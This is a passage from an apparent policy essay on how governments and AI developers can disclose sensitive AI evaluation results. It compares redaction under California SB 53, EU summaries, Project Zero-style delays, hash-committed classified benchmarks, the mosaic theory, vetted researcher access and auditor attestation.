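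AI officials also have some advantages over the flu experts. They already have cleared staff and companies to work with, and they have shown through their trusted partners that they can give selected organisations early access. But a channel for AI findings would still have to reach researchers in other countries, and the flu plan stalled on that problem.

### Redactions and summaries in current AI rules

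The redaction rules in current AI laws mostly cover companies' own documents. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law lets developers redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years.

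The description gives readers a reason they can dispute. If an incident later casts doubt on the company's account, an investigator can compare the stored text with the published version. A company that removed a test score as a trade secret would have to explain why if the score turned out to exceed its own safety threshold.

But the developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A company can therefore claim that even its reason is too sensitive to state, and the section on redactions doesn't require anyone to check that claim when it is made. The duty to describe redactions also doesn't apply to the state, so California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to say when it leaves something out of its yearly incident report. FOIA is stricter with federal agencies. They must normally mark each deletion and cite an exemption,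 but only after somebody requests the document.

The EU relies on published summaries. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers that sign it and make general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission says this is a small number of companies. These developers give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and publish summaries of both where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the developer may leave out anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

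Because a summary is required only "where necessary", developers can argue that none is due, and they do not have to list what they left out. A reader in California may therefore learn more about the gaps than a reader in Brussels. The European regulator can look for omissions by comparing the summary with the full report once both exist. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, for example by demanding information, since 2 August 2026.

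The code gives the AI Office full access, except that developers may redact the Office's copy if a national security law that applies to them requires it. An American company that learned its NSA score in a classified briefing would have to keep that score from the European regulator too.

### Waiting for the patch

Software security has the most experience with delayed release. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker the usual 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the technical details. Otherwise, it normally publishes them when the 90 days are up. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after it reports a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw.

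The deadline matters most because it prevents the maker from prolonging the secrecy by working slowly. The early notice helps too, since users know a patch should be coming and can complain if it doesn't arrive.

Bird flu had no equivalent of a patch, so if the papers had described a lethal airborne virus, they would have been about as dangerous after 90 days as before. Some AI findings become less dangerous with time. An agency could publish an exploit once users have had time to install the fix, and a test task once it has stopped using it. It could publish the finding that a closed model can carry out some attack once an open-weight model can do the same, which would take four to seven months by AISI's estimates.

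An agency that controls the event that triggers release can delay it, for instance by never retiring a task. A final release date would prevent that, provided it came much sooner than the ten-year default for classified information.

### A classified benchmark, partly published

In the earlier example of an imaginary NSA benchmark, a model solved 62 of 100 secret tasks. The agency could publish a good deal about the benchmark without releasing any of the tasks.

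| What the agency publishes | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skills tested | 40 tasks on finding flaws, 40 on exploiting them, 20 on moving through a network | Does a high score mean that the model can break in, or mainly that it finds bugs? |
| Number of tasks | 100, with one attempt at each | How much of the score could be luck? |
| Scoring rule | One point for a complete attack, none for a partial one | Did near misses count? |
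| Threshold as a band | Somewhere from 60 to 70 | Is a model clearly covered or clearly not? |
| Result with its uncertainty | 62, with a 95% range of 52 to 71 | How close was the decision? |
| Fingerprint of the tasks | 64 characters, published before the test | Did anyone change the tasks after seeing the result? |

In this example, the range of 52 to 71 includes the whole band. A reader would learn that the decision was close, whichever way it went, and that repeating the test might have reversed it.

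A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If the agency publishes the fingerprint of its test tasks before the test and releases the tasks some years later, anyone can run the formula on them to check that they are unchanged.

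With a separate fingerprint for each task, the agency could release ten old tasks and keep the other 90 secret. It would have to add a long random number to each task before computing the fingerprint, so that someone who guessed the task's exact wording couldn't confirm the guess. When it released a task, it would have to reveal that task's number too.

Someone other than the agency should pick the ten tasks, because officials would be tempted to release their best work. A public lottery would work. Ten random tasks would almost certainly expose a badly broken test. If 35 of the 100 tasks were impossible, the chance of drawing none of them would be only about 1%. If only five were impossible, the chance would be 58%, so the draw would probably miss them all.

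ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, already combines public rules with secret tasks. For its test ARC-AGI-2, it published the scoring rule and more than a thousand puzzles, and withheld two sets of 120. One set is for competition entries, which run without internet access. The other is for commercial models and is only "semi-private", because those models run on their makers' servers, where the makers could see the puzzles. An NSA benchmark would have the same weakness unless the agency ran the model on computers the developer could not monitor.

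ARC Prize also had people try the puzzles, and at least two people solved each puzzle in the scored sets within two attempts. Outsiders therefore have some evidence that the hidden puzzles are solvable. The NSA could publish a similar figure for its own experts.

Even with all this information, a developer could not score its own model on the secret tasks. The agency could help by publishing the scores of a few open-weight models on those tasks. The developer could then compare its own model with them on public tests. Outsiders still could not tell whether the tasks resemble a real hospital's network or whether the threshold is sensible. Releasing information about the benchmark also would not explain how officials choose trusted partners.

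### Can readers piece the fragments together?

Officials often object that pieces of information that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, an argument American lawyers call the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted it as a reason for letting the CIA withhold details that might help a foreign intelligence service identify its sources. The theory is sometimes right, but it is very hard to refute because an official can always suggest that there is another piece the requester hasn't seen.

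In the benchmark example, if a score of 62 did not lead to designation and a score of 65 did, readers could narrow the threshold to three possibilities. If the agency rounded both scores to the nearest five, readers would see 60 and 65, which would leave eight possible thresholds within the band. Readers would lose little from the rounding, since luck alone could easily move a score by nine points.

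Repeated scores can also leak information about the tasks. For its first test, ARC Prize used the same 100 private puzzles in several competitions. By late 2024 entrants had received about 10,000 scores, and the organisers warned that each one could reveal a little about the puzzles. An agency that tests a dozen models a year and publishes only total scores would leak far less.

The objection is most serious for redaction, because the surrounding text gives clues to the missing words. The flu experts in Geneva worried about this, though they were speaking of knowledgeable scientists. A redaction can still stop people who could follow a recipe but not reconstruct one. A summary gives fewer clues but is easier to slant. Delay works if everyone who holds part of the information waits for the same patch before publishing. Vetted access makes nothing public until a researcher publishes or leaks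 something. An auditor's plain yes or no gives people almost nothing they could combine with other facts.

Officials who rely on the mosaic theory should be able to show a judge or an auditor, in private, which combination of details they fear. They could do this easily for exact scores near a threshold, but it would be much harder for the fact that a benchmark has 100 tasks.

### Vetted readers as a new group of insiders

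Redaction, summaries and delay give everyone the same text on the same day, although a delay prolongs the advantage of companies that have already seen the full version. Vetted access creates new insiders, because a researcher who has read the NSA's tasks knows what the agency worries about. An AI company might pay well for that knowledge even if the researcher never revealed a task, and companies that could not afford to hire such a person would fall further behind.

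The EU's Digital Services Act limits this problem in another field. It lets vetted researchers obtain data that very large online platforms do not publish. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, be able to keep the data secure, and make their results public free of charge. Because the law lists these conditions, a rejected applicant can see what to fix, while a company that wants to become a trusted partner under the American review has no such list to consult.

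The flu board's members were also insiders, since they read papers that the public could not. But the board published its votes and the minority's reasons, so outsiders knew that six of the 18 experts disagreed and why. A panel of cleared researchers could report on a classified benchmark in the same way, without describing any task. However, the government would presumably choose the panel and could leave out its own sharpest critics.

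Attestation creates the fewest insiders and requires the most public trust. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. The AI companies that signed the accord with the administration are also to hire their own auditors.

An auditor also needs a standard to check against. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis written for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular safety standards and only required developers to explain their own approach. An auditor could have confirmed that a company followed its plan, but would have had no legal standard for judging whether the plan was any good.
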